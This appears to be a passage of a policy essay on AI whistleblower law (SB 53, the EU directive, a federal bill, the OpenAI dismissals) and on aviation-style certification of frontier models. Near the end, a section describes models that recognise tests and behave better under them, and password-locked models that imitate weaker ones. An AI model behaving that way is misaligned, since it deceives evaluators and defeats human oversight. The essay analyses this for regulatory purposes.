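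The state's own penalty for retaliation is small. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, and a large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

$10,000 ÷ $500 million = 0.002% of a year's revenue

A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more, but the employee would have to bring it.

### The amendments of September 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. The legislature narrowed this protection in early September 2025, shortly before it passed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

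Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that sponsored the bill, explained the reasoning to the San Francisco Public Press. If the law protected too many people, he said, more of them might use it unfairly. Developers worried about losing trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office did not say who had asked for them.

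Federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads already protected reports about practices that may be legal, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and those laws also cover contractors. Protecting such reports was new for AI, and Wiener called it a bold new step.

Leaving out contractors is probably the most harmful change to the whistleblower rules. Developers often hire them for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. They may be the first to see a dangerous failure, and a company can drop them more easily than employees by not renewing their contracts.

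### Reporting inside the company

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, the developer must update the person who made a report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

These rules would have fixed some, but not all, of the weaknesses at Boeing, where employees often did not hear what happened to their reports. The law keeps a report away from an accused director, but doesn't stop the company from giving it to an accused middle manager to investigate.

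Anonymity is also hard to preserve in a small team. If four people ran a test, a report about it narrows the suspects to four. LawAI found that an employee may use the channel in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe the report. Someone with an honest but weakly supported suspicion could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under that law.

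The main developers have published some of their own rules on reporting. In October 2024, OpenAI released its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline and says that employees may go to government agencies. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Google's code of conduct, which is not specific to AI, includes a confidential helpline.

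A published policy doesn't show whether an internal reporting channel works. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish how many reports they receive, how long they take to investigate them or how many they substantiate. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports it receives from covered employees, but the summary won't cover reports made only inside the company.

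### Europe's reporting tool

In November 2025, the European AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected violations of the EU's AI Act. People can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous, and an encrypted inbox lets officials ask them further questions without learning who they are. By contrast, nobody can follow up on NASA's aviation reports once NASA has removed the names.

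Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. It covers current and former employees, contractors, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The protection for relatives matters because, as LawAI notes, spouses often both work for AI companies. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

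The directive still concerns breaches of the law, including those that are very likely to happen. Since the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, a failure to deal with a danger may itself be a breach. A bigger limitation is that the directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, so a researcher in San Francisco can use the tool but can't count on European law to protect her job.

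### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would close several gaps in California's law. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or their own managers. They could report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. They could also report security weaknesses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system.

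A whistleblower who faced retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under the same procedure as in aviation. If the department did not decide within 180 days, the whistleblower could go to federal court and ask for a jury. A whistleblower who won would get the job back, double the lost pay, and compensation for other losses.

Sayidali and colleagues consider this bill the strongest proposal so far but want three changes. The first is to punish companies for writing contracts that waive these rights, which the bill would only make unenforceable. Many employees don't know that such a contract is void, so they may stay silent anyway. The Securities and Exchange Commission already treats silencing agreements as violations in themselves, and one of its cases led to an $18 million penalty. SB 53 also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. The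 other two changes would extend protection to unpaid outside researchers and state clearly that taking back equity counts as retaliation.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, listed no action after the bill's referral to a Senate committee that month. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In October, the National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit, was still campaigning for Congress to pass Grassley's bill.

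Other bills could give whistleblowers someone more useful to report to. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills from late 2026 that would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where employees could bring them concerns in person, as nuclear plant workers do with resident inspectors.

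### The dismissals at OpenAI

Two disputes at OpenAI in 2026 show how hard it can be for outsiders to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline.

In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns weeks earlier. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

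Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, which the company did not name. Some of the information reportedly concerned the design of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

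The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's leaders a week later. They say that the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, gives more of their accounts:

- Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes.
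- Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
- Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan identifies the evaluator as METR.

All three say they don't believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

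Koch, who runs a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired researchers for doing so. The charge is serious, but its merit depends on what the researchers shared and whether OpenAI had authorized it. When Koch wrote, OpenAI had not published evidence for its side. It may have good reasons not to if the information is sensitive, but its account is hard to check without that evidence.

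The law may not help the researchers even if their account is right. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, said that California law generally protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups. He thinks there probably shouldn't be one, but he did not take a side on the firings.

However, their complaints inside OpenAI may have been protected if they told a manager about a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. If they could show that such a complaint contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information.

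### A missing test result

Suppose an evaluator in California works for a large developer. Her team asks a new model 203 times for help with making a biological weapon. It refuses 200 times and gives useful help three times. In its published safety report, the company states that the model refused all 200 valid requests, having excluded the other three as technical errors. She has read those three answers and thinks they were genuine.

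If she is right, the omission matters. Assuming that each attempt is independent, someone who tried 100 times would have this chance of getting useful help at least once:

1 − (200 ÷ 203)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 77%

SB 53 gives her a good basis for a report, because a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk is itself a violation. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the statement was misleading, and doesn't have to show that the model could kill more than 50 people. The company could still defend the statement successfully, since the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, and test runs do sometimes fail for ordinary technical reasons.

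Her protection depends on whom she tells.

| Whom she tells | Is she protected? | Can they check the claim? | What can they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager or the anonymous channel | Yes | Yes, they have the test records | Correct the report, though the company would be judging itself |
| California's attorney general | Yes | Probably only with outside experts | Demand records and sue for up to $1 million per violation |
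| CAISI, the federal testing center | Probably, as a federal authority | Yes, if the developer cooperates | Advise, but not order a correction |
| The European AI Office | Unclear, since she works in California | Partly, with its own staff and contractors | Demand records, test the model and fine the company |
| A member of Congress | Unclear now, but yes under the federal bill | Only with outside experts | Ask questions in public, or seek a committee subpoena |
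| METR | No | Yes, if the developer gives it access | Publish, within the limits of its agreement |

The attorney general looks like her best choice outside the company. The office can act. In the week of the October firings, it issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. But it would still need a biologist and someone who understands how the test software fails to judge whether the model's three answers gave real help. Without them, the office might accept a plausible explanation from the company, as the SEC did with Madoff.

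SB 53 would not protect her if she were a contractor. If she worked for an embedded assessor, even the federal bill might not help, because it protects people from an employer that pays them, and METR, for example, takes no payment from Anthropic. The bill would not stop a developer from ending an unpaid assessor's access after an unwelcome finding.

### Keeping secrets while reporting them

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. A description of how a company stores its models could help a thief, the details of a successful biological weapons test could help a terrorist, and information about how a company trains its models could help a competitor. An employee who sends such material to a friend at a safety group may do harm even if they mean well.

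Confidentiality is a better reason to control who receives reports than to limit who can make them. A contractor who tells the attorney general about a misleading statement exposes no more secrets than an employee who makes the same report. California could therefore protect contractors without letting anyone else see confidential information.

The law already limits what officials can do with reports. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Before passing a report to another agency, the attorney general must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The EU directive treats a report that contains trade secrets as lawful if it meets the directive's conditions and the person reporting had reasonable grounds to think the information was necessary.

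A secure channel can also limit how much sensitive material it collects. The evaluator can leave out the three dangerous answers and write that the team made 203 requests, that the report counts 200, and that a particular set of test records would show the difference. The attorney general can then demand those records, and an expert can read them on the company's premises. This also protects the evaluator, since she has copied nothing that the company could accuse her of stealing.

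Agencies would still need strong security of their own, as Beri and Baker recommend for an AI whistleblower office. A database of faults that developers haven't fixed would be very attractive to hackers.

Now that developers are inviting in private assessors, employees also need clearer rules about speaking to them. A developer could tell its staff in writing which assessors they may speak to, on which subjects, and who can approve an exception. Employees would then know when they were taking a risk, and if the company fired someone for talking to an assessor, a court could compare what that person said with what the company had allowed.

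## Does the comparison between aviation and AI hold?

People who want outside inspection of AI developers often cite aviation, either as a model or as a warning. Anthropic proposed an FAA-style testing regime in 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, and three earlier proposals also draw on the FAA's record. But *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, concludes that none of them offers a complete template for AI.

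The comparison holds up well on conflicts of interest, because an employee who judges her employer's product faces much the same pressure whether the product is an airliner or an AI model. It is weaker on testing, because nobody yet knows how to show that a frontier model is safe in the way engineers can show that an aircraft door latch is strong enough.

### Independent auditors instead of employees

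Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to check developers' safety claims using confidential material such as training records, board minutes and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance. An audit at the first level matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second level, which they want the leading developers to adopt soon, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Audits at the top two levels are not yet feasible. Governments would set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones.

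The 737 MAX has been cited as evidence that companies should not certify themselves. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA perceived undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. These figures are a good reason to take certification away from company employees. They don't show that private auditors would do it better, since no such auditor reviewed MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. TÜV Rheinland was independent of the management of PIP, a breast implant maker, and still missed the industrial silicone in PIP's implants.

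Brundage and colleagues recognize that a developer could replace a strict auditor, and cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. They call for rules against developers shopping for a lenient auditor, and for other ways of paying auditors. The Gujarat experiment, in which the auditors were also outsiders, suggests that an auditing scheme needs these rules from the start.

### A type certificate for AI models

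*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a federal regulator that would have to approve a model before training and again before release, in a process based on the FAA's type certificate. The requirement would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

1. Before training, the developer submits the model's design, its safety and security measures, and predictions of what the model will be able to do at several points during training.
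2. During training, the developer tests saved versions of the model. If the model far exceeds the predictions, the regulator can require tighter security or pause the training.
3. Meanwhile, the regulator draws up a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans a test for each.
4. After training, the developer runs the tests. The regulator gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of them, ideally without saying in advance which ones.
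5. After release, the developer reports incidents, and the regulator inspects and can withdraw its approval.

*Certified Safe* calls the FAA's process "remarkably successful" and notes that there had been only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the two 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad, but approving a dangerous design is just as much a failure wherever the aircraft crashes.

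The third step is the hardest to copy. FAA requirements can be very exact: an airliner with two engines, for example, must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%, or 12 feet for every 1,000 feet forward, once it is 400 feet above the takeoff surface. When a design has unusual features, the FAA adds special conditions, as it did 32 times for the Airbus A380. But nobody knows which requirements would together make a frontier model safe to release. *Certified Safe* rates five of 12 practical challenges to its own proposal as "deep", including writing this list of requirements and showing that a model meets it.

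Special conditions also depend on the regulator knowing what is new. Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an older system, and an AI developer could describe a new training method in the same way.

The threshold for approval would also go out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing power. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A model from late 2023 with 7 billion outperformed it:

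280 ÷ 7 = 40 times smaller

A fixed threshold would therefore miss more and more capable models, unless the regulator kept lowering it and took on more work.

### Private regulators with a license

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) suggests that governments should set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy services from one of these regulators but could switch to another. The regulators could inspect companies, impose fines and invent their own methods of supervision. They would compete on cost and efficiency, and the government would suspend or revoke the license of any that failed to achieve the required results.

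Clark and Hadfield treat the ODA as a warning about both self-regulation and weak supervision. They cite an FAA inspector who oversaw nearly 400 people doing manufacturing work on the agency's behalf and reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. They then imagine that Boeing had spun off its safety staff into a separate company, and that the FAA had told this company to guarantee that new aircraft were safe and that a typical pilot could learn to fly them within a day.

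Staff at such a company would not have had to take orders from Boeing's managers. But Boeing would have been one of very few possible clients, and the company would still have needed the right to see Boeing's simulator tests. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge the shortage of clients, warning that two or three AI companies would be too few to support a competitive market. If the five or so frontier labs shared three private regulators, each regulator would have one or two clients and could lose half or all of its income by offending one of them.

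They find a more hopeful example in medical devices. Under a program that began full operation in 2017, regulators in five countries accept a single audit of a manufacturer by a private firm, and they observe some of these audits themselves. By August 2018, 14 firms were auditing 2,711 manufacturers:

2,711 ÷ 14 ≈ 194 manufacturers per firm

A firm with 194 clients can lose one without serious harm. Clark and Hadfield say it is too early to tell how well the program works, and the number of participants doesn't show whether devices became safer.

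The proposal for private regulators also needs results that a government can measure. An accident rate might work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to count, but it would not work for rare catastrophes, because a careless private regulator could have a perfect record for years.

A newer idea is to have a single regulator, so that developers couldn't look for a more lenient one. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, the private organization that oversees US brokers. However, FINRA regulates its own members, so an AI version would need strong government supervision to keep a handful of developers from running it.

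### Precise standards

FAA inspectors can check an aircraft against thousands of specific rules. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that AI regulation lacks the numerical limits on failure that aviation has. A critical aircraft function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. According to the paper, there is no recorded commercial crash due to a failure in software that met DO-178, the industry's main software standard.

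This can be true despite the MAX crashes, because MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do. A software standard can help ensure that a program meets its requirements, but those requirements may be dangerous.

Aviation engineers don't prove such a low failure rate by testing alone. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no failures in *n* hours can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ *n* per hour. For a rate of one in a billion, that would take

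3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours ≈ 340,000 years

Aircraft engineers estimate how often each part fails and combine those estimates. Boeing did this for MCAS, though with a questionable assumption. Nobody can do it in the same way for a frontier model, because its behavior comes from billions of numbers that don't correspond to separate parts with known failure rates.

AI developers do have the advantage of being able to test many copies of a model at once. They could show that a model fails on fewer than one in a million requests by running three million test requests without a failure. This is feasible if a computer can recognize a failure and the test requests resemble real ones.

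Aviation regulators have not solved the problem of certifying AI in their own industry. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) finds that traditional certification is inadequate for AI that is opaque and unpredictable. Europe's aviation regulator set up an AI task force in 2018, but standards bodies have mostly dealt with less critical uses, such as planning routes and maintenance.

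*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) agrees that aviation's methods fail for AI systems, but argues that aviation's rules for documents could still apply to those that specify how an AI should behave. The paper promotes its own method for applying them. Such rules could make a developer's commitments easier to check, but they don't guarantee clear documents, as Boeing's scattered and outdated papers on MCAS show.

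An inspector can also check how a developer works. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. For example, an inspector could confirm that a company ran every test it promised, even if the inspector didn't know whether those tests were good enough.

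The shortage of standards therefore weakens the case for copying the type certificate. Inspectors with few rules to apply also have to rely on their own judgment, which makes it more important for regulators to have expertise.

### Visible failures

An airliner crash is widely reported, and independent investigators publish the cause. An AI failure may leave no comparable evidence. If a model helps someone plan an attack that never happens, or puts a subtle flaw into a company's software, the developer may not notice and the public may never learn of it.

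This makes incident reports and whistleblowers more important for AI than for aviation. *Beyond Training* discusses a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to improve incident reporting under the EU's AI Act by borrowing two features of aviation. Reports would be separate from liability, and independent bodies would investigate incidents. Freedom from punishment would probably encourage reports, as it has in NASA's system, but the Southwest case suggests that it shouldn't cover ongoing violations.

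Visible crashes also give aviation companies a reason to be careful, because frightened passengers stop flying. A developer whose model quietly harms people who aren't its customers has less to lose. But when a developer does notice a failure, the failure may be easier to study than a crash, because the developer can give the same model the same input thousands of times if it has kept the records.

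### The speed of change

Boeing is still building new versions of an airliner that the FAA first approved in 1967. AI developers replace their best models within months and often change them before then. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for their autumn 2026 assessment. Suppose that a similar assessment began on the day a model came out, and that the developer replaced the model after six months, or 26 weeks:

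11 ÷ 26 ≈ 42%

More than two-fifths of the model's time as the company's best would have passed before the assessors finished, even without any delay in publishing.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that regulators focus too much on how AI systems perform in tests and too little on what they do after release. This is a good criticism of a system that relies on a single approval, but the FAA can ground an aircraft years after approving it, and *Certified Safe* proposes giving an AI regulator similar powers.

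Rapid change in AI is a reason to place assessors inside AI companies long-term, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It is also a reason to check things that change more slowly than models, such as security, reporting channels and who can stop a release.

The speed of AI development would help a regulator in one respect, though. *Certified Safe* points out that a developer needs a new approval every year or so to keep up with its competitors, so it would soon suffer if the regulator stopped trusting it. Boeing seeks approval for a new design much less often.

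### Few companies, high salaries

The small number of frontier developers makes competition between private regulators difficult but direct government inspection easier than in aviation, where the FAA deals with many manufacturers and thousands of suppliers.

Hiring inspectors for AI would be harder than for aviation, because the pay gap between government and industry is wider. Clark and Hadfield hoped that safety researchers would leave the developers to found private regulators, which could pay more than the government. Independent groups such as METR have partly fulfilled that hope, though they lack a regulator's powers. The pay gap is therefore a reason to use outside experts, provided the government keeps enough experts of its own to judge their work.

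### Models that recognize a test

Unlike an aircraft latch, an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested, and may behave better during the test than afterward.

The closest precedent comes from the car industry, where Volkswagen put "defeat devices" in 11 million vehicles. The devices reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. The company gave regulators false, technical-sounding explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told the regulators the truth.

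An AI developer could cheat in a similar way. *Certified Safe* cites research showing that a model can be "password-locked", so that it imitates a weaker model unless someone enters a password. But a model might also learn to behave differently during tests without anyone at the company intending it, in which case no employee would have a secret to reveal.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests, an inspector would expect to see

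1,000 × 10% × 1% = 1 failure

There would be ten in 1,000 real tasks. More tests of the same kind would not correct the error, because the inspector would still see only a tenth of the true rate.

Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may recognize a test and behave differently during it. This is the difference that most weakens the case for certifying models by testing them. Regulators would also need to examine records of real use, study what happens inside the model, and talk to the people who trained it. Unannounced checks would help against a dishonest developer, but they would help against a model that behaves differently under test only if the tests also looked like ordinary work.

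### The case against inspecting too soon

Skeptics of regulation argue that early rules could lock in bad tests, which developers would keep working toward even after researchers had found better ones. *Certified Safe*, which favors regulation, notes that AI models master nearly all standard tests within a few years, after which the tests can't distinguish a good model from a better one.

Evidence from aviation supports this argument. Boeing relied on the FAA's four-second guideline to estimate how quickly pilots would react to MCAS, although no study backed the guideline. Without an official number, Boeing might have had to find out how long airline pilots took to react.

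Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would set the criteria for letting a developer use a model to build its successor, and who would decide that the model was safe enough. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely and would rather apply existing laws within each industry. These questions are fair, but someone has to answer them even without regulation, and at present the developer usually does.

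Lawmakers could also pass a framework before the institutions it needs exist. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's proposed framework gave far more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on how to measure risk or who would assess it. A law like this could remove the states' reporting rules before a replacement was working.

The danger of premature tests is a good reason not to write particular tests into law. It is a weaker objection to giving inspectors access to companies, requiring incident reports or protecting whistleblowers, because none of these depends on a particular test. *Certified Safe* suggests starting with broad principles and adding specific rules as regulators learn. That would avoid writing weak tests into law, but regulators would need more skill, because a broad principle is harder to apply than a numerical limit.

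The people who know most about building frontier models will probably stay inside the companies whatever governments do. A regulator could still do useful work without them, because finding a fault, such as MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, can take less knowledge than building the system. But the developer's own staff may be the only people who understand some of the evidence about the newest models. Governments would then have to rely on those employees for part of the inspection, as the FAA does at Boeing, and protect them from the same kinds of pressure.
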